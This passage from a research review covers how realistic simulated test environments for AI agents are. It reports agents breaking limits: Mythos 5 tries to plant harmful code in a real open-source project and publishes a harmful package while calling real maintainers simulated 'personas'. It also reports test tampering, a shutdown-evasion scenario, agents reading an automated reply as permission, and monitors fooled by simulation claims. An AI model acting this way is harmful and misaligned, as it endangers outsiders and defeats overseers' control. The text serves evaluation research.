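If the judge can't tell them apart, the win rate should be about 50%. The 62% accuracy in the institute's coding comparison corresponds to a win rate of 38%, although the two studies used different judges and transcripts.

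A judge that finds everything suspicious still has to choose, so the comparison doesn't depend on how suspicious the judge is in general. But it depends heavily on which real transcripts are used. Kissane and colleagues used two sets. One held 25 of the first author's Claude Code sessions, and the other held 30 transcripts split equally among Claude Code sessions, harmful requests to a chatbot, and chatbot conversations with people in unusual or vulnerable situations.

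A judge that compares simulated transcripts only with ordinary coding sessions can pick the more harmful or dramatic transcript without finding any flaw in the simulation. Kissane and colleagues showed this by having judges compare real transcripts with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often mistook harmful chatbot requests from real users for tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so a win rate also depends on the judge.

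Even a win rate of 50% would not prove that the agent believed in the world. The agent can check a suspicious detail by making another tool call, which a judge reading a finished transcript cannot do. But an agent busy with a long task may overlook flaws that the judge finds because the judge was told to look for them.

### Real prompts, tools and codebases

Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to test a simple improvement to Petri. The auditor normally invents the agent's system prompt, tools and code. The researchers gave it a library of real ones to copy or adapt, with an index of suggestions for each situation.

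The main experiment used five debugging scenarios. In each, the agent had to fix a real bug, but one of the project's tests was impossible to pass. The user had asked the agent not to change the tests, so changing that test counted as cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the auditor, the agent and the judge, and each scenario ran 10 times. The judge compared only the final branch of each audit with the real Claude Code sessions.

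The library raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real system prompts and tool definitions also helped substantially without the codebases. The library contained code that closely matched the five scenarios, such as a real bug in a plotting package, but less relevant codebases were only slightly worse. With less relevant code, the auditor more often ignored the library and made up its own project.

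More realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for this kind of cheating, tampered slightly more in the realistic versions, but the uncertainty was large. The simplest explanation is that these models behave much the same whether or not the setting looks artificial. But the realistic versions still fooled the judge in only 32.8% of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain which situation they are in, and the experiment may not have made them certain enough.

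They also tried a scenario with higher stakes. The agent, this time Claude Sonnet 4, works through a queue of small coding tasks until it receives an alert that a new model will replace it within five tool calls. It can edit the script that will shut it down. The library made almost no difference in this scenario.

| Scenario | What the auditor had | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging with an impossible test | Seed instruction only | 4.6% |
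| Debugging with an impossible test | Seed instruction and real material | 32.8% |
| Shutdown | Original seed instruction and real material | Near 0% |
| Shutdown | Rewritten seed instruction | 15.0% |
| Shutdown | Rewritten seed instruction and real material | 19.3% |

The rewritten version placed the shutdown inside a detailed machine-learning project and gave the agent a lot of work to do. That helped more than the real material did, which fits the idea that the task was revealing that this was a test. The shutdown rows can't be compared directly with the debugging rows because the shutdown rows used the mixed set of real transcripts.

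The real material also raised the win rate on three routine programming tasks, used as a check because they contained nothing suspicious. It did so with both a weaker and a stronger auditor in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kissane and colleagues also gave the auditor examples of real users' messages for five tests of flattery, conversations in which the user's own words are most of the environment, but the messages it wrote were not much more convincing.

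For one of the debugging scenarios, Kissane and colleagues also looked at the judge's reasons when it correctly identified the test. With the real material, the judge called the transcript "too clean" much less often and cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often, but it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often. The researchers think this is because a richer environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of. An invented project with three short files gives the simulator few facts to contradict, while each later reply about a real codebase must fit thousands of lines, so added detail can replace one sign of a simulation with another.

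### An agent that took real people for characters

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that an agent had mistaken real people for simulated ones. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into practice machines and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, and in its reasoning it called the people who ran the project "personas", though they had nothing to do with the exercise.

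Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took a summary of the run from just before a key step in the attack, removed its misleading descriptions of real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real outsider. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with an internal version of Petri generating the tool results so that nobody could be harmed. In separate copies of the run, they asked the model whether continuing would hurt a real person.

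With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it did not change its actions to match. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI character, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it cited the computer's clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument from the answers of the models they tested, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

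They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on what would let it finish the task. Other models also showed a gap between their answers and actions, but a smaller one. For some, the gap nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real instead of whether a real person would be harmed, so its size depends on the wording of the question.

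The follow-up took place in a simulation, so the model's doubts might have been justified there. But Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of these runs whether its tool results were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it expressed such doubts too often for them to trust the results.

### One hundred simulated scenarios

In the investigation, published in November 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how common this behaviour is. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in Petri, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts and named the systems in scope. The researchers measured how far each model went towards attacking outsiders. The most serious step was an attempt to deliver harmful code to an outside project.

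| Agent | Took the most serious step | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
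| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so its score is weaker evidence of restraint. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may be too low, since most of its runs filled the context window before reaching the turn limit.

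The column on fabricated results covers only one form of simulation awareness. A cybersecurity exercise may contain an imitation of a public website, so an agent can believe that the site is fake while trusting that its tools really contacted it. Most of the models considered whether the internet services were simulated. All except Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and a single run often contained both statements.

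Astra went further and usually decided that the tool results themselves were made up. It was right, and in some cases it had found a real error, such as a bug in a simulated test for human users. But Souly and colleagues found in their September report on Astra that it also reported errors that didn't exist. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as synthetic because it had counted 63 characters.

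Astra sometimes cited the artificial setting as a reason for attacking, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be on real systems. However, simulation awareness can't fully explain such attacks, because Mythos 5 took the most serious step almost twice as often as Astra and seldom called its tool results fabricated.

An experiment in the September report supports the same conclusion. In ten scenarios chosen because Astra often attacked in them, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks reached the most serious step in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and 4 of 49 with it. The world was equally artificial in both versions, so Astra's behaviour also depended on what it took to be permitted. Without the sentence, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its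 best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval.

OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The institute found more misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol, but the two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI sampled ordinary work, while the institute wrote scenarios likely to bring out one kind of attack and switched off the safeguards designed to block it.

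The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better on the 100 scenarios, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test.

Asking the models afterwards does not settle how often they suspected a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 an open question about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. Either it had often recognised the test without mentioning it, in which case counting spoken suspicion seriously underestimates how often it suspected one, or the question made it think of the possibility, in which case its answers are little evidence of what it thought while working.

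METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a low rate of such tendencies is reassuring only with separate evidence that the model wasn't hiding its behaviour, and METR argues that a conventional test before release can't supply that evidence.

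### Does misbehaviour in an unreal world count?

An agent that attacks people it believes are fictional has not obviously done anything wrong. A person who robs a bank in a video game hasn't shown a willingness to rob one in real life. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) made a similar argument about other exercises, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic wrote that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

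In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's statements about them. Its new analysis focused on a run in which Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the real internet while calling its surroundings a simulation.

When separate copies of Mythos 5 read the tool results from that run one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly interpreted new evidence that way only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed a decision point with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before.

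The model's beliefs still mattered. When a tool result explicitly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It probably needed much stronger evidence to stop than to start.

Anthropic's analysis covers its own incidents, not the one at the institute, but Järviniemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the agent says that the world is simulated. Their main reason is that agents also say this when it is false, so an agent that is willing to attack whenever it considers the world unreal will sometimes attack real people. Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how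 often a model showed simulation awareness in OpenAI's internal use.

An agent that is usually right that its target is simulated can still do substantial harm. If it goes ahead whenever it puts the chance of a real target at 5%, and that estimate is accurate, one attack in 20 would hit somebody real. In one of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 gave the same 5% estimate. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

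The September report on Astra gives two further reasons. First, the agent may have talked of a simulation to justify what it was going to do anyway. Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets it had called probably real. Second, the attacks broke the rules of the exercise, which applied whether or not the environment was simulated.

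That last reason is sound but proves less than the others. Breaking the rules of a practice exercise is a failure to follow instructions, which is less serious than being willing to harm strangers. To conclude that an agent is willing to harm strangers, an evaluator needs evidence that it would act the same way if it believed the people were real. The replays provide that evidence for Mythos 5. The evidence for Astra is weaker because Astra nearly always had good reason to think its tool results were fabricated.

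In a fully simulated test, the agent's claim that nothing is real is true, so it is hard to tell whether the claim is a careful inference or a convenient excuse. Evaluators can learn more by varying the evidence about whether the world is real, as Anthropic did, and checking whether the agent's actions change along with its words. One version of the stockroom test could include a phone call from a customer whose hospital pump has failed, and another could state that the warehouse is a training exercise. If the agent skips the manager's approval equally often in both, its remarks about the simulation probably don't explain its behaviour.

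Such misbehaviour should therefore count as a warning, but its rate in the simulation is not an estimate of the rate in real use. Astra's 32% could be too high if disbelief made it bolder, or too low if it behaved better in some of the other runs because it suspected its conduct was being tested. Leaving out every run in which the agent calls the world fake would not fix this. It would remove 89% of Astra's runs and leave an unusual group in which the simulator happened to be convincing or the agent happened not to comment. It would also excuse any agent that uses the claim as a pretext for breaking rules. Automated monitors can make the same error. When Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

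## Keeping the world state outside the language model

In most of the tests described so far, the only record of the simulated world is the history of the run, which the simulator must reinterpret at every call. The alternative is to keep a separate record, such as a small database, and treat it as the truth about the world. The language model can still write what the agent reads, but a mistake in its text no longer changes how many pump seals are on the shelf. *Web World Models* (2025) proposes this division for websites whose content a model generates on demand. Ordinary web code holds the state and the "physics" of the world, and the model adds descriptions and stories.

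### Propose, check and commit

In its general form, the design repeats five steps each time the agent acts.

1. **Read.** The harness fetches the current state s from the record.
2. **Propose.** The language model reads s and the agent's action a, and proposes a list of changes Δ.
3. **Check.** Program code applies Δ to a copy of s and tests the result against the rules of the world.
4. **Commit or reject.** If every rule holds, the copy becomes the new state s′. Otherwise the state stays as it was.
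5. **Write.** The model writes the reply from the state that is now in the record.

Suppose the stockroom has a rule that units on hand and units shipped must add up to 12. The agent ships order 118 with the manager's approval. The simulator makes the silent error described earlier, confirming the shipment without reducing the number on hand.

| | Before the call | First proposal | Second proposal |
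|---|---|---|---|
| On hand | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Reserved | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shipped | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| On hand plus shipped | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| Outcome | | Rejected | Committed |

The code sends the rejected proposal back to the model with the rule it broke. The agent sees only the final reply, and the next stock listing shows 7, the number in the record.

The harness has to distinguish the simulator's mistakes from the agent's, which it can do by checking the agent's request before asking the simulator for any changes. If the agent tries to ship 5 units without approval, it should get the error message a real stock system would send. If the simulator gets the arithmetic wrong, it should try again before the agent sees anything.

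A check also catches only the errors that break its rules. If an order is for 5 seals and the model proposes shipping 4, the record shows 8 on hand and 4 shipped, which still adds up to 12. To catch that error, the check needs a more specific rule that shipping an order removes exactly the quantity ordered. Once the rules specify every change this precisely, the code can work out the new state without a proposal from the model.

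The model can still misreport a correct state in its reply. This does less damage than if the model kept the state itself, because the next call reads the record instead of the false reply. The agent may already have acted on the false reply, though. For structured replies, code can fill in the numbers and leave only free text to the model.

Existing systems divide the work in several ways.

| Design | What program code holds | What the language model does during a run |
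|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance | The state, the rules and the replies | Nothing |
| Checked proposals | The state and the rules | Proposes changes, writes text |
| State and tool code in the prompt | A copy of the state | Works out every change and reply |
| A second model as record keeper | At most, checks on the form of a call | Works out the state, the changes and the replies |

### Programs written by language models

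A language model can write the environment's code before the test starts and then play no part in running it. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It takes tasks from existing datasets and infers what kind of environment each one needs. A model then plans the state, rules and tools and writes them as a Python class with one method for each tool.

To test the result, one model calls the tools without seeing their code. Some of its calls are deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the code, the tool's reply and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 calls, the system discards any environment whose tools behaved correctly on fewer than 85% of them. This left 191 environments with about 19 tools each, at roughly $1 per environment. Liu and colleagues later used these programs to measure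 how well language models simulate.

The system also writes a starting state, tasks that fit it, and functions that inspect the state at the end. In the stockroom, such a function would check that 7 seals remain and that order 118 has shipped, whatever steps the agent took.

Song and colleagues, like most of the teams that followed, built their environments to train agents. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,000 environments backed by SQL databases, with an average of 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code each. The team wrote the tasks first, then built a database and tools that made them possible.

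They also trained agents of three sizes on the same tasks and tools, once with the generated code and once with GPT-5 simulating the tools. At every size, the agents trained with code scored higher overall on all three benchmarks. On one tool-use benchmark, the middle-sized agent scored 53.8% before training, 65.9% after training with code, and 52.5% after training with the simulator. This is only indirect evidence about tests, but it is what one would expect if the simulator often gave the agents false feedback.

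Later systems add further safeguards. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a model writes tests that check, among other things, whether the database changes correctly after each call, and another model repairs the code that fails. *BehaviorPilot* (2026) forbids tools from using the clock or random numbers for any value they store, so the same calls always lead to the same state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers AutoWebWorld, where each website is a finite state machine, so a program can list its states and check the possible paths between them.

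These checks make a world consistent but not necessarily like any real workplace. The model that writes the code in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) has no internet access and invents each application. *Terrarium* (2026) instead bases its specifications on web searches and on recordings of agents using a particular real application.

With a program, an evaluator can also find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *EvolveScaler* (2026) generates long texts about changing situations by having a program produce the events and then rendering them in natural language. To answer a "what if" question, it removes some events and runs the program again. In the stockroom, an evaluator could remove the agent's careless promise, rerun the program, and check whether the shelf still holds the same number of seals.

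### State and code in the prompt

To reduce simulator errors, Liu and colleagues put the current state and the tool's source code in every prompt, as in their benchmark, but still let the model generate the state changes. General-purpose models got most state changes wrong even with this information, so the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter simulator on 6,230 examples, with a planned mix of failed calls, lookups, and small and large changes.

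This small model scored 3 points higher than the best large one on the benchmark, a difference of only 12 of the 400 samples, and the large models were running without their reasoning mode. The small model was up to 10 points ahead on calls that changed one to four fields, but calls that changed five or more were still very difficult for it too.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the large models with the small one in EnvScaler's process for generating environments. The number of environments that passed the 85% threshold rose from 191 to 204, and costs fell by more than 90%. But Liu and colleagues warn that this validation is circular, because the quality filter uses material similar to the model's training data. A higher pass count is an improvement only if the filter still rejects bad environments.

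The remedy is also of limited use in agent tests. An evaluator who has the state and working code for the tool can run the code, which would get every one of these changes right. Predicting the result makes sense mainly when the code can't run, for example because it depends on a company's private servers.

### A second model as record keeper

Some systems keep a written state but have a language model update it. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe such a system at PayPal. One model, M₁, writes the tool's reply r, and another, M₂, updates the state:

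r = M₁(s, a)

s′ = M₂(s, a, r)

The prompts say that a fact may enter the state only if it was there at the start or if a tool with permission to change data created it, but no program enforces this rule. The reply also comes before the update, unlike in the loop above, so a false reply can end up in the record. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that their state manager is "still an LLM, not a database" and may make subtle errors when several records change at once.

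They cite an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls, across 49,331 conversations, as evidence that the rule works. But the judge scored whether the agent invented calls, parameters or results, not whether the simulator invented facts. Nobody had compared the judge's scores with human ratings, and there was no comparison version without the state manager.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rehearse a task in simulation before it uses the real tools. Code first checks that the tool exists, that the call has the required arguments, and that each argument has the right type and falls within any stated range. In a test on one benchmark, these checks caught every such error. A language model then looks for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol. It caught 63% to 71% of those. Checking commands in code would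 make a simulated world less permissive, because badly formed commands would never reach the simulator.

Gecko's state is a text summary that a model updates after each call. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the success rate of a GPT-4o agent on tasks with several rounds fell from 72.0% to 68.0%. The agent rehearsed in Gecko and then did the final work with real tools, so these rates measure how useful the rehearsal was, not how often the simulator contradicted itself.

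### Proxy State-Based Evaluation

In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, another PayPal team (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) used a model-written state to score agents. Their method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, is meant to check the final state of the world, as benchmarks with real databases do, without the need to build a database.

Each test starts from a written scenario with the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the facts in the system, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. One language model plays the user and others play the tools. After every tool call, a state tracker reads the whole history and infers what the database would now contain. The tool simulators read this inferred state before they answer the next call. At the end, a judge compares the last inferred state and the transcript with the expected state and behaviour.

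Khedar and colleagues' state manager updates its own previous output, so its errors can carry over. The tracker rebuilds the state from the history each time, so it may correct an earlier mistake. But it records a change whenever the tool's reply reports success. If the simulated stock system wrongly accepts a reservation for more seals than are available, the tracker will record it and will read the same false reply at every later step.

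Chuang and colleagues tested agents on 51 scenarios, running each 10 times. According to a model judge, the tool simulators invented unsupported information in 1.33% of runs and the simulated user did so in 0.67%. When GPT-4o, a weaker model, tracked the state, the tool simulators' rate rose to 3.61%. Removing facts from the scenarios also led to more invented information, so the low rates depend on carefully written scenarios.

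The tracker produced wrong updates more often than unsupported facts. Three people checked 50 of its inferred states, each taken just after a tool call, and judged 46 (92%) correct by majority vote. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 81% to 97%.

The paper reports that the judges agreed with people more than 90% of the time, a figure that combines easy and hard questions. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and the reported agreement between them and the judge was 94.7% for invented tool information, 94.7% for invented user information and 82.7% for whether the agent had achieved the goal, an average of 90.7%. Invention was so rare that raters who always answered "none" would also agree almost every time, so the 82.7% is the relevant figure for an agent's score.

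Even the reported 82.7% agreement may be too high. The paper describes it as the share of conversations in which all three raters agreed, but no whole number out of 50 gives that percentage. It would fit an average over pairs of raters, in which case all three agreed less often.

Five agents ranked in the same order when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the default judge, and again when it also replaced the simulators and the tracker. But replacing only the judge lowered the agents' scores by 5 to 12 points. The method therefore looks more useful for comparing agents whose scores aren't close than for measuring how often any of them succeeds.

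### Story worlds with checked facts

The closest existing system to the propose, check and commit loop comes from interactive narrative. Clerc and colleagues represent a story world as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the wolf is in the forest". An operation η has preconditions Pre, facts it adds (Add) and facts it deletes (Del). If every precondition is in the current set w, the new set is

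Result(w, η) = (w \ Del) ∪ Add

which means that the program removes the deleted facts and then puts in the added ones.

The player can type any command. A language model looks for an existing operation that matches the command, and writes a new one if there is none. Code then checks the operation's preconditions and either applies the operation or rejects it, leaving the world unchanged.

This check is incomplete because the model that writes a new operation also writes its preconditions. In a stockroom built this way, an agent might ask for a transfer from another warehouse. The model could write an operation that adds 100 seals and has no preconditions, and the code would apply it. A test would also need rules that no new operation can override, such as a limit on the total number of seals.

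Clerc and colleagues compared three drama managers on a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter. The open manager mostly responds to the player and sometimes adds an event. The repairing manager does the same until no operation is possible, then searches for new events that could bring the story back on course. Under the third manager, the other characters each act independently every turn. GPT-5 mini played the hunter in 100 sessions per manager. The scores run from 0 to 1.

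| Property | Open | Repairing | Independent characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency: share of the player's proposals applied unchanged | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Manager's control over events | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author's intent: how much of the planned story survives | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness: whether the story can continue and finish | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Repair raised the share of stories that reached their goal from 52% to 80%. For example, it can rescue the story when the hunter kills the wolf too early. A test should leave repair out because, like accommodation, it can hide an agent's mistake. The scores for independent characters also show that checking facts doesn't keep events close to a plan, since almost none of the author's story remained even though the program checked every operation.

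None of the four properties measures contradictions, so the study doesn't show how much the checked facts improved consistency. *Open-Theatre* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did measure coherence, but in a system with a searchable memory and no rules. With the memory switched on, a model judge's coherence ratings rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5 in the simplest of three set-ups and from 4.0 to 4.6 in the best.

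A model can still contradict a fact stored in its memory, and this memory also favours recent events. By default, a memory from four scenes ago has half the weight of a current one. That may suit characters in a play, but an old reservation in a stock system counts as much as a new one.

### What a strict record costs

Keeping the world state outside the language model requires someone to write the world's rules. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build by hand. Environments written by models cost far less, but much of that cost comes from checking them. EnvScaler's environments cost $1 each, and testing accounts for about three quarters of that.

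A program also can't handle requests its developers didn't foresee. If the stockroom agent asks whether the customer would accept 4 seals now and 1 next week, a program with three tools can't answer. A language model can play the manager and reply sensibly, but its reply may contradict the record. If the manager writes "fine, go ahead" and nothing sets the approval field to yes, the ship tool will reject an order that the manager has just approved. The harness can avoid this by making the simulated manager record a decision before writing the message.

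A consistent world can still have wrong rules. Wang, Xu and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 environments from their own system and 100 from EnvScaler.

| | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with at least one bug | 74–83% | 83–88% |
| Tasks that a bug makes impossible | 12–14% | 47–57% |

Many of the bugs affect only unusual inputs. The difference in impossible tasks may arise partly because EnvScaler generates its tasks after the code exists. Still, all of EnvScaler's environments had passed its own tests, and a model judge had rated them highly for correctness.

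If a programmer writes the approval rule as "4 or more units" when the brief says "more than 4", the stockroom will wrongly require approval for orders of 4 in every run and for every agent. This is easier to deal with than a simulator's error, which may come and go, because the evaluator can reproduce it, correct one line and run the test again. But until somebody notices the mistake, it can make a task impossible.

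For this reason, Wang, Xu and colleagues use a judge that reads both the transcript and a list of database changes to decide whether an agent succeeded. The judge can also attribute a failure to the environment. Agents trained on its verdicts did better than agents trained on verdicts from code alone or from a judge without the database, apart from one tie.

### New details with a written log

A record can't contain everything an agent might ask about, and existing systems handle the gaps in opposite ways. Khedar and colleagues tell their simulator to return an error for anything that isn't in the state. Gecko's prompt requires the model to invent realistic data when a lookup finds nothing. In an optional "synthesis mode", Gecko stores the invented data as part of the true state so later replies can use it. This is late commitment with a written log, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure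 whether it prevents contradictions.

A test could use both policies, depending on whether a fact can affect the score, though none of these studies has tested this proposal. Facts that can affect the score, such as the number of pump seals, would go into the record before the run. The model would invent harmless details, such as the supplier's phone number, when the agent first asks for them. Code would check each invented detail against the rules and the recorded facts, then write it to the log before the agent sees it. Every later reply would take the detail from the log.

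Where there are too many important facts to write down in advance, a program could generate them when needed:

value = draw(seed, item, field)

The seed is a number fixed at the start of the run. The draw depends only on the seed and on which fact is missing, so an agent would find the same number of seals in stock whether it listed the stock first or promised 5 seals first.

If an auditor rolls the run back, the harness would undo the agent's actions but keep the logged details, so every branch takes place in the same world. Contradictions that no rule covers would still get through, such as a supplier in Norway whose parcels arrive from Peru within an hour. To find out how many remain, an evaluator could run the same scripted agent with and without the log and count the replies that contradict earlier ones.

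## Making simulated tests resemble real use

A separate record can keep a test world consistent, but the agent may still recognise the world as a test. Some researchers have tried to make tests look more like real use by correcting what the auditor invents, one message at a time. Others start from real software or recordings of real sessions, so the auditor has less to invent.

### Filtering what the auditor writes

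The realism filter in Petri 2.0 is a language model that checks each message the auditor is about to send. If a message looks too implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the agent sees it. The filter should catch accidental signs of a test, such as a tool result that contradicts an earlier one, but leave in whatever the scenario needs. Anthropic says that the line between the two is not always clear and that the filter sometimes flags too much or too little.

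Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions. When these were vague, the auditor had to fill in details and often did so unrealistically, so the new ones include more background, with specific and varied names and places. Anthropic removed wording that told the agent outright that nobody was supervising it.

On Claude models, the median reduction in how often agents mentioned being tested was 37.2% with the filter alone, 21.7% with the new instructions alone, and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned a test in 30% of audits would still do so in about 16% with both methods. If the two methods worked independently, the combined reduction would be about 51% (1 − 0.628 × 0.783), close to the measured 47.3%, so they seem to remove mostly different signs of a test.

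Anthropic's researchers developed both methods by checking whether models said they were in a test. They expected the methods to reduce unspoken suspicion too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

### Realistic messages in a staged conversation

A conversation can look staged even if each message is plausible. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a write-up from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports an experiment that shows this. The researchers gave Petri's auditor a tool for writing user messages. The tool used a base model, which continues text and has no training as a chat assistant. The base model's prompt contained many real messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, each paired with a short description. The auditor described the message it needed and chose from several drafts.

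The researchers tried the tool on five tests of sycophancy, with 10 audits each. A judge compared the audits with 25 real conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation. When the judge saw only the first user message, the tool raised the realism win rate from 23% to 47%, close to the ideal of 50%. When the judge saw whole conversations, the tool did not improve the win rate.

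The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the tool, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour as a sign of a test in 7% of cases, compared with 21% without it. But it still often cited the harmful subject matter and what the researchers call a "clean narrative arc", such as a mental health crisis that escalates in neat stages.

A tidy storyline is a more informative sign of a test than harmful subject matter. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited the subject matter but rarely the storyline. Real people bring up disturbing subjects, but their conversations seldom develop so neatly. The tool could not fix the tidy storylines because the auditor still decided what happened next. An auditor that steers events towards a story can therefore make a test less believable as well as less fair.

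### Letting the agent's model criticise the test

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single check with repeated revision, called critique refinement, each time the auditor acts.

1. **Draft.** The auditor drafts what the agent will see next, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. **Criticise.** A separate copy of the agent's model reads the conversation and the draft, and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
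3. **Rewrite.** The auditor revises the draft.
4. **Compare.** Another copy of the agent's model picks the more realistic of the old and new drafts, and the winner goes into the next round.

In the stockroom, the auditor's first draft of the manager's reply might be "I approve the shipment of 5 pump seals for order 118." The critic might point out that a busy manager wouldn't repeat the whole request, and the auditor might shorten it to "ok for 118, thx". The auditor's context keeps only the chosen draft, so discarded drafts don't fill it as abandoned branches do in an ordinary Petri audit.

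In the main experiments, the auditor started with four drafts and put each through two rounds. The four results then competed in a knockout. One turn therefore takes about 31 model calls instead of one: 4 drafts, 8 critiques, 8 rewrites, 8 comparisons and 3 knockout matches.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran this version on 149 of Petri's seed instructions, with rollbacks switched off and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The agent's own model also judged how realistic each audit was by comparing it with real chatbot conversations and coding sessions.

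| Agent | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Agents also mentioned less often that they were being tested, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. But even at the best figure, 26%, the judge identified the audit in about three quarters of the pairs.

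Stronger models were better at telling simulated transcripts from real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mistook ordinary Petri audits for the real transcripts in 66% of pairs in a related experiment with a different auditor. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 12% of pairs and Opus 4.7 in 3%. A simulation that convinces today's agents may therefore not convince stronger ones.

Repeatedly criticizing and revising one draft helped much more than generating extra drafts. With Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 16 rounds on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each critique removes a particular flaw, while an extra draft is just another sample from the same auditor.

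The same model critiques and judges the audits, so the auditor might only be learning that model's preferences. To check, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge coding audits of Opus 4.8, and vice versa. Critique refinement still raised the win rate.

### How the critic changes the test

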